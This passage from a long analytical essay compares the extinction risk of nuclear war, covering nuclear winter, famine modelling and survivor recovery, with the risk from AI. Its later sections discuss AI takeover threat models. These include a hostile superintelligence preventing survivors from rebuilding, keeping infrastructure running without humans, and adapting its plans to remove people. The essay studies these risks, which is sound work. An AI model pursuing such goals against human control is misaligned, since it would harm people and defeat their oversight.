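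Seven years later, *Climate and Smoke*, by Turco, Toon and colleagues, described the original figures as first-order estimates. The calculations behind them used average sunlight for the whole year and treated land and ocean separately, although heat from the ocean keeps nearby land from cooling as much. According to *How Would Nuclear War Affect Climate?* (Ross 2025), large studies later in the 1980s softened the most extreme predictions but still found that a war between the superpowers would cool the whole planet catastrophically. Researchers also turned their attention from freezing to hunger. *Nuclear Famine* (Harwell and Harwell 1986) reported on a two-year international project about the indirect effects of nuclear war. According to the medical volume in which that chapter appeared, starvation would probably kill more people than blast, burns and radiation.

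### Targets

Soot comes mostly from burning cities, so the number of weapons that hit cities matters more than the size of the arsenals. The National Academies review sets out four scenarios for other researchers to model. In the largest, the United States and Russia fire 2,000 warheads, of which 400 explode in or beside urban areas. A war between the United States and China uses 400 warheads, 180 of them in or beside urban areas, and one between India and Pakistan uses 150, 20 of them in or beside urban areas. In the last, one country explodes a single warhead away from any city as a show of resolve.

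The committee assumed that each country would use about half of its weapons, because some would be in reserve or under maintenance and others would fail or be destroyed before launch. It also assumed that each country would aim most of the weapons it used at military targets, to stop the enemy from firing again.

These wars are much milder than the ones behind the best-known famine estimates, which a team led by Lili Xia of Rutgers University published in 2022. The largest war in Xia's study is the one with 4,400 weapons on cities. Their combined yield is 440 megatons, compared with 88 megatons for the urban weapons in the committee's largest war. If soot were proportional to the yield exploded over cities, the committee's war would put about 30 million tonnes into the stratosphere, compared with 150 million in Xia's. Xia's largest war between India and Pakistan uses 500 weapons, but the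 two countries have only about 330 between them.

The proportional estimate is only a rough guide, and the committee made no estimate of its own. It warned that the number of warheads could be more than twice what it had assumed, or less than half. Many military targets are also close to cities. A government that had lost its capital might not limit itself to military targets, and nobody has seen how leaders behave after a few hundred nuclear explosions. The committee gave no probability for any of the wars it considered.

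### Fires and soot

Whether a bombed city burns depends on what is in it. In Hiroshima, separate fires merged into a firestorm, in which a huge column of rising air draws in wind from all sides and nearly everything inside burns. The Nagasaki bomb burned only about a quarter as much area. According to the National Academies, the possible reasons include less fuel, gaps that stopped the fire from spreading, and hills that shielded buildings from the flash.

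A rough calculation makes clear how much depends on fuel. Suppose 100 bombs each burn 13 square kilometres, about the area of the Hiroshima fire, that every square metre holds 160 kilograms of material that burns, and that 2% of it turns into soot:

*100 × 13 million m² × 160 kg × 0.02 ≈ 4.2 million tonnes of soot*

With 10 kilograms per square metre, the same 100 fires produce only about 260,000 tonnes. Researchers have mapped the fuel in forests but know much less about the fuel in cities. Concrete towers may burn less readily than the wooden houses of 1945, but the plastics in modern buildings give off a lot of soot. It is also unclear how well collapsed buildings burn, since a blast can put out flames but leave rubble smouldering. The National Academies list all of these questions as unresolved, along with what share of the smoke is black carbon, which absorbs the most sunlight.

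### Getting the soot high enough

Rain removes most smoke from the lower atmosphere within about a week, so it does little lasting harm to the climate, but smoke in the stratosphere can stay there for years. Smoke that initially rises to just below the stratosphere may still reach it, because sunlight heats the dark particles, which warm the surrounding air and rise with it.

Scientists watched smoke from the Australian bushfires climb from 14 to 30 kilometres between January and March 2020, which is good evidence that soot can lift itself. But those fires sent up at most about 20,000 tonnes of soot, and Xia's mildest scenario has 250 times as much. There is less evidence from burning cities. The plume from the firestorm after the bombing of Hamburg in July 1943 reached an estimated 9 to 12 kilometres, near the bottom of the stratosphere at that latitude.

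Researchers disagree most sharply about this step. In 2018 Jon Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos National Laboratory, which designs American nuclear weapons, modelled a war in which India and Pakistan explode 100 bombs of 15 kilotons each. Earlier studies had assumed that 5 million tonnes of soot would reach the upper atmosphere. Reisner's team simulated the fireball, the spread of the fire and the rise of the smoke, and fed the results into a climate model. The fires produced about 3.7 million tonnes of soot, not far below the earlier figure, but most of it stayed below about 12 kilometres. The cooling was slight, and none of the simulations produced a nuclear winter.

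Reisner's team also ran its climate model with the full 5 million tonnes of soot at high altitude, and got cooling similar to what earlier studies had found. The two sides therefore agree fairly well about how soot in the stratosphere would affect the climate, but disagree about whether the fires would put it there.

Alan Robock, Owen Toon and Charles Bardeen, three of the main proponents of nuclear winter, objected in 2019 that Reisner's team had modelled the fire on a suburb of Atlanta, which has much less to burn than a crowded city centre in India or Pakistan. A fire with less fuel gives off less heat, so its smoke doesn't rise as far. Other researchers also had trouble checking the result because the data and code were not easily available. Reisner's team answered that Robock's group had built pessimistic assumptions into its own work.

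A 2020 study from another weapons laboratory, Lawrence Livermore, supported the objection about fuel. Benjamin Wagman and colleagues modelled the same 100-bomb war with different amounts of fuel. When 10 kilograms burned per square metre, rain soon removed the soot and the global climate hardly changed, but when 160 kilograms burned, as in historical firestorms, soot reached the stratosphere and cooled the surface. Both camps could therefore be right about the fires they simulated, but there is no survey of how much fuel is in the cities that a war would hit.

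When water vapour condenses in a rising plume, it releases heat, which can lift the smoke several kilometres higher. But the water can also form rain that washes soot out on the way up. The National Academies call this removal a major unknown and say that most current models of rising smoke lack the physics to represent it.

Ross, a historian, explains the dispute differently. He observes that scientists at universities and civilian agencies have generally predicted severe cooling, while those at the weapons laboratories have generally played it down. He attributes this to the laboratories' interest in a nuclear strategy that includes striking first, which makes little sense if burning an enemy's cities would starve the attacker too. His account is a reason to want the Los Alamos code published, but it doesn't show that the simulation is wrong, and the Livermore result fits his division poorly.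 Many of the scientists who predict severe cooling also have an interest, because they want disarmament.

### Darkness and cold

The climate models start with soot already high in the atmosphere. In 2007 Robock and two colleagues simulated the effects of 150 million tonnes, which they thought the American and Russian arsenals of the time could still produce. The average global surface temperature fell by 7 to 8°C and stayed low for years. At the coldest point of the last ice age, the planet was about 5°C colder than it is today.

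Joshua Coupe, Robock and others repeated the experiment in 2019 with a newer model that simulated the growth of soot particles and the chemistry of the ozone layer. The soot fell out faster than in the 2007 simulation, but the first few years were even colder. Temperatures stayed below freezing in summer across much of the Northern Hemisphere. Cooling began within weeks and was greatest two to three years after the war.

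The agreement between the two models is reassuring about the climate physics, which the National Academies also rate as "relatively robust" compared with the other steps. It isn't evidence that a war would produce 150 million tonnes of soot, because both teams used that figure as an input. Two models are also very few, and most of the later work on crops, fisheries and sea ice draws on the same small set of simulations, so an error in them would carry over into that work.

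### Crops and famine

Xia's team fed six of these simulated climates into crop and fishery models to calculate how many calories each country would have. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* gives a cooling range of 1 to 16°C, with effects that could last a decade or more.

| Soot | Weapons on cities | Killed directly | Without food after two years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 million tonnes | 100 of 15 kilotons | 27 million | 255 million |
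| 16 million tonnes | 250 of 15 kilotons | 52 million | 926 million |
| 27 million tonnes | 250 of 50 kilotons | 97 million | 1.4 billion |
| 37 million tonnes | 250 of 100 kilotons | 127 million | 2.1 billion |
| 47 million tonnes | 500 of 100 kilotons | 164 million | 2.5 billion |
| 150 million tonnes | 4,400 of 100 kilotons | 360 million | 5.3 billion |

The first five rows are wars between India and Pakistan. In all six wars, hunger kills far more people than the bombs do, and most of those who starve live in countries that took no part.

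In the mildest case, calories from the main crops would fall by 7% over the first five years, more than in any year since international records began in 1961. In the worst case, they would fall by about 90% in the third and fourth years. Fishing could not make up the difference, because wild ocean fish supply few of the world's calories. The National Academies cite an estimate that catches would fall by 30% after the worst war, and eventually by 70% if hungry countries overfished.

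The figure of 5.3 billion in the famine column is the number of people whose own countries could not feed them under the study's assumptions. It does not come from a model of deaths. The team added up the food each country would have once its stores had run out, calculated how many people that food could support on a survival ration of 1,911 calories a day, and counted everyone else. It assumed that international trade in food had stopped, and that people ate half of the grain now fed to animals while livestock got the other half.

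Losses vary widely by country and are worst in the far north, where summers are already short. In the worst case, most countries could keep less than a quarter of their people alive to the end of the second year. Australia, which grows a lot of wheat, is the main exception. In the model, spring wheat there grows about as well in the cooler climate, or better. New Zealand also suffers less than most countries.

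### Storage, trade and substitute foods

How people respond could change the famine figures by billions. Xia's team calculated that 2.5 billion people would go without food after a war that produced 47 million tonnes of soot. They also calculated that the same harvest could feed everyone if people ate all the crops now fed to livestock, wasted nothing at home and shared the food equally across the world.

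The world has about nine months of food in storage. That would cover the shortfall for a year and a half if harvests fell by half, or for ten months if they fell by 90%. The cold would last about ten years, so the stores matter mainly for keeping people alive until they can produce other food. The stores are also unevenly spread, and a country with full granaries might refuse to share.

Trade is more important, but it may collapse first. During the rice crisis of 2007 and 2008, governments restricted exports to protect their own people, which made the shortage worse elsewhere. A nuclear war would give governments much stronger reasons to restrict exports, and might also destroy ports and cut off fuel.

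Other researchers have looked for food that needs less warmth or sunlight, and propose moving hardy crops towards the equator, farming seaweed, building simple greenhouses and growing edible microbes in tanks. Rivers and colleagues (2024) modelled a quick, large switch to such foods with trade continuing, and found it could prevent many of the famine deaths, possibly all. Much of this work comes from ALLFED, a non-profit organisation that promotes these foods, and most of it is still theoretical. In early 2026 scientists were only beginning to grow plants in the dim, cold conditions of a simulated nuclear winter. Countries without money or allies would be least likely to get the new foods.

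Other losses would raise the death toll. Farms depend on fertiliser and pesticides, and the war may have destroyed the factories that make them. Moersdorf and colleagues (2024) estimate that shortages of such supplies could cut harvests by up to 70%, partly in addition to the losses from cold. Xia's model leaves out these shortages. The Nation's *How Worldwide Famine Would Follow Even a “Limited” Nuclear War* points out that the model also omits fallout, ultraviolet light from a damaged ozone layer, and any breakdown of public order, and concludes that the study may understate the devastation.

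### What the National Academies declined to estimate

The National Academies review gives no death toll. The committee ran no models and did not connect any of its four war scenarios to an outcome. Its instructions excluded fallout. The committee said it gave no figures for famine or social collapse because the data and models needed to link a particular war to a particular result do not exist.

The committee found the greatest uncertainty in the first steps, the fires and their smoke, and in the last, how ecosystems and societies would respond. The errors also multiply. Suppose the number of weapons that hit cities, the fuel per square metre, the share that becomes soot and the share that reaches the stratosphere could each be half or twice the best guess. The soot could then be anywhere from one-sixteenth to 16 times the central estimate. The committee's main recommendation was model intercomparison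 projects, in which separate teams simulate the same war with different models and compare the results, as climate scientists already do for global warming.

At the launch in June 2025, committee members urged researchers to focus less on extreme cases. According to Exchange Monitor's *NNSA and National Academies roll out study on enviro effects*, they said that only the larger wars would probably put enough particles into the stratosphere to affect the whole world, and that whether smaller ones did so would depend on the circumstances. This casts more doubt on the high death tolls for a war between India and Pakistan than on those for a war between the United States and Russia.

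Ross called the review comprehensive but cautious, and said it mostly avoided judging which of the conflicting studies to believe. Researchers who study food after nuclear war have welcomed the idea of comparing models, because many results rest on a few simulations. Readers would know more about the most important step if the committee had weighed the Los Alamos fire simulation against the objections to it.

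In December 2024 the UN General Assembly set up a scientific panel to study the effects of nuclear war, the first UN study of the subject since 1988. China was the only nuclear-armed country to vote for it, and the United States abstained. The panel was receiving contributions from researchers by early 2026, and its report is due in 2027.

### From billions of deaths to extinction

Nobody has published a climate or crop simulation in which every human dies. Xia's worst case leaves enough food for about 1.4 billion of the 6.7 billion people in the countries studied. If all 360 million people killed directly were among those 1.4 billion, about a billion would remain. Something else would have to kill all but one in 200,000 of them to bring the population below the tournament's threshold of 5,000.

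The model omits ultraviolet light, disease, lost fertiliser and fighting over food, which could kill a great many of the billion. It also stops counting deaths at the end of the second year, just before the worst harvests. The death toll could therefore exceed five billion. Analysts at Johns Hopkins APL, a defence research laboratory, argue that governments have tended to underestimate the physical consequences of a nuclear war, and that nobody can yet assess all of them together.

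To cause extinction, these effects would have to be overwhelming everywhere, including in places that still had food, such as Australia and New Zealand. The good results for those two countries depend on a single crop model and on national averages, and both countries could face large numbers of refugees while short of imported fuel. Those problems could well kill most Australians, but it is much harder to see how they would kill all of them, since the survivors would have more farmland per person than before.

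Some of the remaining ways a nuclear war could kill everyone involve larger arsenals than today's. The world had about 65,000 warheads in 1985, five times as many as now, and it could build that many again. China is expanding its stockpile and could have 1,000 warheads by 2030. A future war with several times as many weapons used on cities might produce more soot than anyone has put into a modern model, although the darkening levels off once the smoke is thick enough to block most of the light.

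The studies fairly strongly support the claim that a large nuclear war could kill billions of people if it burned many cities and the soot rose high enough. They do not support the claim that it would kill everyone, and the probability of extinction given such a war cannot be derived from them. An estimate of 1 in 1,000, or 1 in 100, depends on a judgement about what would happen to the last billion people, which the studies do not model.

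## Survivors and recovery: Rodriguez, Grilo and Shulman

The crop studies' estimates end with about a billion people still alive. Rodriguez (2020), in *What is the likelihood that civilizational collapse would directly lead to human extinction?*, started from roughly that point and asked whether the survivors of a catastrophe would die out within a generation. She assumed that the catastrophe had happened and that farming, water, power, transport, telecommunications and government had then failed worldwide for more than six months. She did not estimate how likely the catastrophe was.

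### Rodriguez's three cases

| Example | Deaths | Survivors | Extinction within a generation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pandemic that leaves buildings and climate intact | 50% | 4 billion | "exceedingly unlikely" |
| Nuclear war with nuclear winter | 90% | 800 million | "very unlikely" |
| War with nuclear and biological weapons | 99.99% | 800,000 | "fairly unlikely" |

The post's summary and conclusion both call extinction "unlikely" in the last case, though one sentence calls it "fairly likely", which a commenter took for a slip. Rodriguez's best guess is that extinction becomes more likely than not between 80,000 and 8,000 survivors. A billion survivors would be more than ten thousand times the higher figure.

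Rodriguez's threshold is so low because a species needs few members to continue. She takes 100 to 1,000 people as the smallest group with enough genetic variety, but even a smaller group would not be doomed. She notes that today's ten million Ashkenazi Jews descend from about 350 people who lived 600 to 800 years ago.

Survivors would also have time to learn, because shops, warehouses and fuel tanks would still hold supplies. The fewer people were left, the longer these would last. For 800,000 people, even the scarcest goods would in theory last 50 years, so how long supplies remained usable would depend mainly on how soon they spoiled.

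Most people alive today could not feed themselves without shops, but between one and two billion are subsistence farmers, and the rest would have books to learn from. More than a hundred well-equipped men on the Franklin expedition died in the Arctic because they lacked skills that the local Inuit had. Rodriguez checked a best-selling survival handbook and found nearly all the knowledge that would have saved them and other lost explorers.

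Her main argument is about geography. Survivors would live in scattered groups, and humanity dies out only if every group does. If there are *n* groups, each with the same chance *p* of dying out, and the fate of one doesn't affect the others, then:

*chance of extinction = pⁿ*

These are her results for 800,000 survivors:

| Groups | Chance that each dies out | Chance of extinction |
|---|---|---|
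| 800 groups of 1,000 | 99% | 1 in 3,000 |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 99% | 45% |
| 80 groups of 10,000 | 90% | 1 in 5,000 |
| 8 groups of 100,000 | 80% | 17% |

She considers 90% the highest reasonable figure for a group of 10,000, and 80% for one of 100,000. So even her upper limits produce results from 0.02% to 17%, depending on how the survivors are spread out.

The formula also assumes that the groups' fates are independent, and Rodriguez acknowledges that her figures are too low if they are not. A nuclear winter would chill everyone at once, and people who had lived through the same war might all distrust strangers. If something had a 2% chance of killing every group together, the chance of extinction would be at least 2% however many groups there were, which is 60 times the figure for 800 groups.

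If the 800,000 survivors lived in bands of ten, each band would have to find others within a generation or so. Rodriguez calculates that a band would need to cross an area about the size of Oxfordshire to meet the next one, if survivors were evenly spread, met no mountains or seas and wanted to be found. Fear of infection might make them hide instead. Her two main uncertainties are whether scattered groups would meet and how often droughts, storms and epidemics would strike. She says she spent about an hour on each.

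### The routes she left out

Rodriguez's analysis covers only extinction that follows fairly directly from the collapse. It does not consider a second catastrophe, centuries of stagnation, or a recovery that ends in permanent tyranny.

A year later, in Wiblin and Harris's interview, Rodriguez discussed stagnation, the worry that survivors might stay at a low level of technology until an asteroid or a supervolcano killed them all. Her best guess is that recovery would take a couple of thousand years at most. Population could rebound faster than that. At the peak growth rate of the 1960s, about 2.2% a year, 800,000 people could become eight billion in a little over 400 years. At the pace of early farming societies, that would take nearly a thousand years.

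Technology may not recover as fast as population. People lived among Roman concrete buildings for many centuries before anyone made comparable concrete again, and at least one group of Tasmanians apparently lost the ability to make fire. Still, humans and their ancestors survived with simple tools for somewhere between 100,000 and a million years, so natural disasters that could wipe them out must be rare. If one occurred on average every 100,000 to a million years, two thousand years in a weakened state would carry a 0.2% to 2% risk of extinction. That risk is low, but it could easily exceed the risk of direct extinction.

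A commenter under Rodriguez's post was more worried about war among the survivors. Groups might regain access to nuclear or biological weapons before they restored treaties and law and order, and many would want revenge. A partial collapse that left some systems running might therefore be more dangerous than a total one.

### Grilo's yearly risk

Rodriguez's conclusions are qualitative. Grilo (2024), in *Nuclear war tail risk has been exaggerated?*, estimated the annual risk of human extinction from nuclear war, including the chance that a weapon is detonated at all, at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², or about 1 in 170 billion. He was then a contractor for ALLFED, an organisation that works on substitute foods, so his ties gave him more reason to play the danger up than down.

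| Step | Value |
|---|---|
| Chance in a given year that somebody uses a nuclear weapon in war | 1.31% |
| Chance that the world then cannot produce enough food | 4.22% |
| Chance that everyone then dies | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Product of the three | 5.53 × 10⁻¹⁰ |
| Separate estimate from the history of war | 6.36 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| Geometric mean of the last two | 5.93 × 10⁻¹² |

The 1.31% comes from Metaculus, whose users gave a 29% chance of nuclear use before 2050. Spread evenly over 26 years, that is 1.31% a year (1 − 0.71^(1/26)), close to the historical rate of one year with nuclear attacks out of 79.

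To get the 4.22%, Grilo simulated a million wars, drawing random values for the number of explosions, the share aimed at cities and the soot per kiloton. He then counted the wars that put more than 84 million tonnes of soot into the stratosphere. He read the famine study by Xia's team as showing that, above that level, the world could not feed everyone even if no food were wasted and all of it were shared equally. His estimate assigns no extinction risk to wars below that level, however many people they would starve.

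This step depends heavily on how much soot is produced per kiloton. Grilo had two estimates, one 68 times the other. With warheads averaging 121 kilotons, crossing the threshold would take about 320 of them on cities under the higher estimate and about 22,000, more than the world has, under the lower one.

He then took the geometric mean of the product of the three steps and a much lower estimate derived from 111 statistical models of deaths in past wars. A geometric mean of two numbers, which is the square root of the two multiplied together, gives a very small number a lot of influence. Someone who thought the two estimates equally likely to be right should use the ordinary average, 2.8 × 10⁻¹⁰, which is 47 times his result.

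Grilo puts the yearly risk of extinction from AI at 0.001%, or 1.69 million times his nuclear figure. His AI figure is low compared with Ord's, whose estimate implies a yearly rate about a hundred times higher. Grilo reached his two figures by different methods. For AI he began with a one-in-a-million yearly risk and raised it tenfold on his own judgement, without breaking the danger into steps. The ratio is so large mainly because the factors in his nuclear calculation are small.

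### A mammal's lifespan

The smallest of the three factors, one in a million, has the least evidence. A typical mammal species lasts about a million years, so its chance of dying out in a given year is about one in a million. Grilo uses that rate for humans in a world without enough food.

One commenter objected that a mammal species' million-year lifespan reflects an average over good and bad years, while the calculation needs the extinction risk in a catastrophically bad year. The commenter added that humans, as mammals, should also face a one-in-a-million risk in an ordinary year, so using the same figure after a nuclear war would absurdly imply that the war added no risk.

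Grilo replied that humans are normally much safer than other mammals. Farmers produced about 3,500 calories per person per day in 2010, and only a severe loss of food would put people in the position of a random mammal species. This answers the reductio, because the reply implies that the ordinary risk to humans is lower than one in a million. It doesn't answer the main objection, since a random mammal species in a random year hasn't just lost most of its food.

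The difference could be large. Suppose a species faces a comparable loss of food once every 10,000 years, and only such losses can drive it extinct. Over a typical lifespan of a million years it faces a hundred of them, so each carries a risk of about 1 in 100, ten thousand times the figure Grilo used. But humans are far more numerous and widespread than most mammals, and can store food and plan, which should make their risk lower than that. The typical lifespan doesn't show how these considerations balance.

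Grilo also cites a guess by Luke Oman, a climate scientist who worked on the 2007 simulation of nuclear winter. Oman put the chance of extinction at between 1 in 100,000 and 1 in 10,000 if 150 million tonnes of soot reached the stratosphere. Grilo considers this compatible with his own figure of one in a million, because his threshold is only 84 million tonnes. But his figure applies to every war above that threshold, including those that produce as much soot as Oman's scenario or more. Using Oman's range instead would multiply the product of the three steps by 10 to 100, and the final answer, after the geometric mean, by about 3 to 10.

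### The chance that the model is wrong

Another commenter thought that no calculation about something as poorly understood as nuclear war could support such a low probability. To justify it, Grilo would have to be able to make 170 billion independent predictions of this kind and expect only about one to be wrong.

The commenter supposed a 10% chance that the true risk is above 0.001% and a 90% chance that it is practically zero. The probability to act on is then at least 10% of 0.001%, or one in a million. As a yearly risk, that is about 170,000 times Grilo's estimate. The average is this high even though the true risk is probably close to zero, because nearly all of it comes from the 10% chance of a higher risk.

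Grilo accepted that one should average over one's uncertainty, but expected his estimate to stay astronomically low. He argued that difficulty in modelling a risk makes it more uncertain, but not necessarily higher. As an example, he said that the human body is complicated too, yet nobody is going to grow ten metres tall. The commenter answered that we have measured billions of humans but have never seen a nuclear war between two nuclear-armed states.

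Grilo also pointed out that his model would have to miss 99.9998% of the danger for the superforecasters' nuclear figure to be right. This did not surprise the commenter, who noted that before 2008 a standard model of mortgage securities made their collapse look all but impossible, and nearly all of the real risk lay outside the model. The commenter added that if a random number generator prints 200 zeros in a row, the likely explanation is a bug. Finally, Grilo defended his estimate of one in a million by saying that it already allowed for unknown dangers and would otherwise have been much lower.

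The commenter has the stronger argument. The 10% is only a judgement, but the estimate would still be too low even if that figure were far too high. For the answer to stay at 5.93 × 10⁻¹², the chance that the true risk is 0.001% would have to be less than about 1 in 1.7 million. *Extinction of the human species* (2025), a scholarly review, gives a general reason against such confidence. Extinction would require events that are either very improbable on the historical record or unprecedented, which introduces "deep uncertainty" into any estimate.

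The objection weakens Grilo's ratio much more than his ranking. If the nuclear risk is one in a million a year and the AI risk is 0.001%, AI still ranks higher, but by ten to one instead of 1.69 million to one.

### Shulman and the indirect risk

Carl Shulman, a researcher on existential risk, agrees with Grilo about the risk of direct extinction, which he has long considered overrated. Shulman (2020), in *Comment on "Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction"*, said it was very unlikely that today's arsenals could kill everyone. But he added that the United States and China could build millions of warheads in about a decade if they spent as large a share of their economies on the military as the United States did in the 1950s, and half of that on nuclear weapons. A war on that scale might also involve engineered diseases and drones that hunted down survivors in bunkers.

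In the discussion of Grilo's post, Shulman called Ord's nuclear estimate too high, and said that concern for future generations favours work on AI and, to a lesser extent, on biological risks. But he thought that most of the existential risk from nuclear weapons is indirect, and that Grilo had missed it. A nuclear war could destroy the international cooperation needed to deal with other dangers. It could also release a state's hidden stock of biological weapons when the defences against them had broken down.

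In his most detailed example, a war with Russia wrecks the NATO economies and their supply of computer chips, leaving China's government to dominate the world while somebody is building very powerful AI. One dictator's values might then become permanent. This scenario does not require an extreme nuclear winter.

A commenter on *Nuclear war is unlikely to cause human extinction*, the post Shulman had replied to in 2020, argued that evidence against a war starving everyone within 20 years does not show whether the war would leave civilisation more vulnerable afterwards.

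Grilo answered that he would not be surprised if the chance of a nuclear war leading to such a lock-in this century were below 1 in 100 million. He also complained that analysts often find the best-understood part of a risk to be small, and the discussion then moves to parts that nobody understands. That is a fair warning, but he gave no calculation for his 1 in 100 million. He asked for evidence about biological weapons, and Shulman did not return to the point, though his earlier comment had mentioned that the Soviet Union developed pandemic weapons for use in a nuclear war.

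An invented example shows how much the indirect risk could matter. Suppose an all-out nuclear war has a 10% chance of happening this century and would have a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone directly. The direct risk is then 1 in 100,000. If the war would also have a 2% chance of causing a lasting tyranny or some other permanent loss, the indirect risk is 1 in 500. Ord's 1 in 10 estimate for AI would be 10,000 times the direct risk, but only about 50 times the combined risk.

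In this example, nuclear war has only a 10% chance of happening, so the risk from it could not exceed Ord's figure for AI even if a war were certain to ruin the future. People with lower estimates for AI can be less sure that it ranks above nuclear war. The superforecasters' estimate for AI is 0.38%, though it covers only extinction, and the nuclear risk would match it if a war had about a 4% chance of causing a permanent loss.

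Shulman ranks AI well above nuclear weapons because he thinks its risks are larger and nearer, and that extra effort to reduce them would achieve more. Apart from nuclear work that also bears on AI, he had favoured giving nuclear risk less than 1% of what he would give AI at the margin. His main example, a postwar dictator who makes his rule permanent, also depends on AI, because this would be much harder without it.

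### Free to rebuild

Many advocates also think that survivors of a nuclear war would be free to rebuild once the war and its winter ended, whereas a hostile superintelligence would remain and could stop survivors from ever regaining control. If each disaster left a million people alive, the war might set humanity back a few centuries, while the damage from AI might be permanent.

Grilo extends the contrast even to a war that ends in extinction. He assumes that after an extinction like the one that killed the dinosaurs, evolution would need 132 million years on average to produce another species as capable as ours. That leaves only a 0.05% chance that no such species appears in the Earth's remaining billion habitable years. He expects a similar recovery if a nuclear war led to extinction, but not if AI did. Since evolution has produced a species like ours only once, the 132 million years is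 little more than a guess.

The ordinary version of the contrast holds only if the survivors recover more than their population. *Odds of recovering values after collapse?* (2022) separates the chance that they regain technology from the chance that they then regain good values and political systems. With invented figures of 95% and 70%, the chance of recovering both would be about two in three.

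Nick Beckstead and William MacAskill, two philosophers who have written on the long-term future, expect values, and democracy in particular, to be worse after a collapse. *Would democracy and good values recover after civilisational collapse?* (2026) reviews their main arguments and finds their conclusion too hasty. It rates a return to democracy as quite likely, but mostly recommends being unsure.

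Survivors who rebuilt could eventually make nuclear weapons and AI again, and they might not handle them any better. The war would have delayed the danger from AI without removing it.

The contrast also depends on assumptions about AI. The system would have to keep its power stations, chip factories and repair shops running without human help, for centuries if necessary. It would also have to have goals that conflicted with a human recovery, and be able to prevent one everywhere. A superintelligence might manage all of this, but many AI disasters would not involve one. If terrorists used AI to design a disease that killed a billion people, as Gates fears, no AI would be in control afterwards, and the survivors would be as free to rebuild as the survivors of a nuclear war.

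## Warheads do not decide: the argument of Yudkowsky, Soares and Harari

A hostile superintelligence could notice survivors and might stop them from rebuilding, which a warhead cannot do. Yudkowsky and Soares base much of their comparison of the two dangers on this difference. They make the comparison in ten points in *Won’t AI differ from all the historical precedents?*, a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025).

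### The ten points

Four of the points concern what a weapon can do by itself. Nuclear weapons are not smarter than humanity, and they do not copy themselves, improve themselves or make plans. A country that builds a warhead owns it, and its scientists need not worry that it will surpass them and resist being owned.

Nuclear weapons are hard to make, and building one does not let anybody deploy 100,000 copies a week later. Venture-backed companies are not multiplying the world's stockpile by ten every year. Engineers can also calculate roughly how powerful a bomb will be before they build it.

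Two more points are about attitudes. Physicists agree that nuclear explosions kill people, and no faction of them argues that everyone would be safer with their own bomb. World leaders work hard to avoid nuclear war, if only because it could kill them and their families. The last point is that a realistic nuclear war would probably leave people alive to rebuild, which is consistent with the crop studies.

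Only the point about survivors bears directly on the conditional extinction probability. The points about companies and leaders describe how carefully people handle each technology, which could change even if the technology did not. Some people already want that change, and by September 2026 the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI had all called for slower development, according to The Indian Express's *How ‘rogue’ AI agents became a ‘warning shot’ about humans losing control*.

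The points about ability compare existing weapons with a hypothetical superintelligence, since today's AI is not smarter than humanity. They may show how dangerous a superintelligence would be, but they don't show how likely anyone is to build one.

Yudkowsky and Soares grant that AI could be easier to manage than nuclear power in one respect. Nobody can choose the physics of a reactor, but people who knew exactly what they were doing could choose a great deal about how an AI thinks. They add that nobody is close to having that knowledge.

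An earlier, longer list by Yudkowsky also made two claims that the 2025 list does not: that a full nuclear exchange would be hard to start without a human deciding to, and that weapons factories are relatively easy to spot.

### Harari's tool and agent

Yuval Noah Harari, an Israeli historian, argues in *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* that AI is an agent, whereas every earlier technology was a tool. People who invent a printing press decide what to print, and people who invent an atom bomb decide which cities to bomb. He argues that an AI starts to make such decisions itself and will eventually decide which new AIs to develop. About a year earlier, according to Taylor (2023) in *‘Sapiens’ author says AI is an alien threat*, he still called AI a tool, though the first that "can make decisions by itself".

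Harari's main example is social media. Companies set their algorithms to keep people on the site longer, and the algorithms learned to promote hatred, fear and greed because these worked best. Nobody at Facebook had told them to spread outrage. The example shows a system reaching its goal by means its makers did not choose. But the companies chose the goal and could have changed it once they saw the results, so the example falls well short of a machine deciding which cities to bomb.

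Harari also fears AI bureaucrats, a different danger from a machine that kills everyone. In an interview after a public event in September 2024, he said that the robot rebellion of the films was "nowhere in sight", according to Gardels, in *Hollywood Miscasts AI As The Terminator*. He called the AIs of the time "idiots" outside a narrow field, which is no longer true of the general-purpose agents of 2026. He said that a brilliant tax lawyer would be helpless on the savannah, but inside the legal system she has more power than all the lions in the world. Once AIs run parts of every bank, hospital and army, nobody can simply switch them all off.

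If that loss of control were permanent, it would be an existential catastrophe, but it need not cause extinction. Taylor's article had a headline claiming that AI could "wipe us out", while Harari's own phrase was "the end of the period dominated by human beings". In *Artificial Intelligence*, a guest essay for a bookseller, Harari adds that nuclear technology posed one major threat that everybody could imagine, while AI creates hundreds, including financial crises, religious cults and totalitarian empires. More threats are harder to prepare for, but they are not necessarily deadlier, and none of these three would kill everyone.

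### What agency could add

Agency is the ability to choose actions in pursuit of a goal and to adjust them when something gets in the way. It could make a danger worse in four ways. An engineered virus is a useful third case to compare with nuclear weapons and AI because it spreads without any goal.

| | Warhead | Engineered virus | Goal-directed AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harm without a human decision | Only by accident or automation | Yes, after release | Yes, while it runs |
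| Adaptation to countermeasures | None | Blind mutation | Planning |
| Pursuit of survivors | None | None | If its goal gives it a reason |
| Effects known beforehand | The explosion, but not the famine | Poorly | Poorly |

### Harm that nobody decides on

A virus needs a human decision or a laboratory accident only at the start. After that, people infect one another without meaning to. If each case led to two more, one infection would become more than eight billion after 33 doublings, although immunity and quarantine would slow the spread long before then.

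Computer code can spread in the same way. Azhar (2026) recounts in *AI doesn't need a mind to run amok* that Robert Tappan Morris, a graduate student, released a self-copying program in November 1988. It infected about 6,000 computers within a day, a tenth of the internet at the time. Morris only meant to measure the size of the network, but a bug made the program copy itself far too often. Neither a virus nor Morris's worm tries to reach an outcome, so harm can spread without human decisions or anything resembling agency.

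### Adapting to countermeasures

If people dig a shelter that a warhead cannot crack, the warhead does not look for another way in. A virus can get past a vaccine, but only if copying errors happen to produce a variant that can. Evolution favours variants that spread, which are not always the ones that kill.

In 1950 Australian scientists released the myxoma virus to control rabbits. At first it killed more than 99% of the rabbits it infected. Within a few years the virus had adapted, and more rabbits survived. Milder strains had largely replaced the original because a rabbit that lives longer can spread the virus for longer. The surviving rabbits were also more resistant.

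A goal-directed AI could instead work out why a plan had failed and choose another. If its plan required people to be out of the way, a milder version that spared them would fail, which is the clearest difference between pursuing a goal and merely spreading.

### Going after survivors

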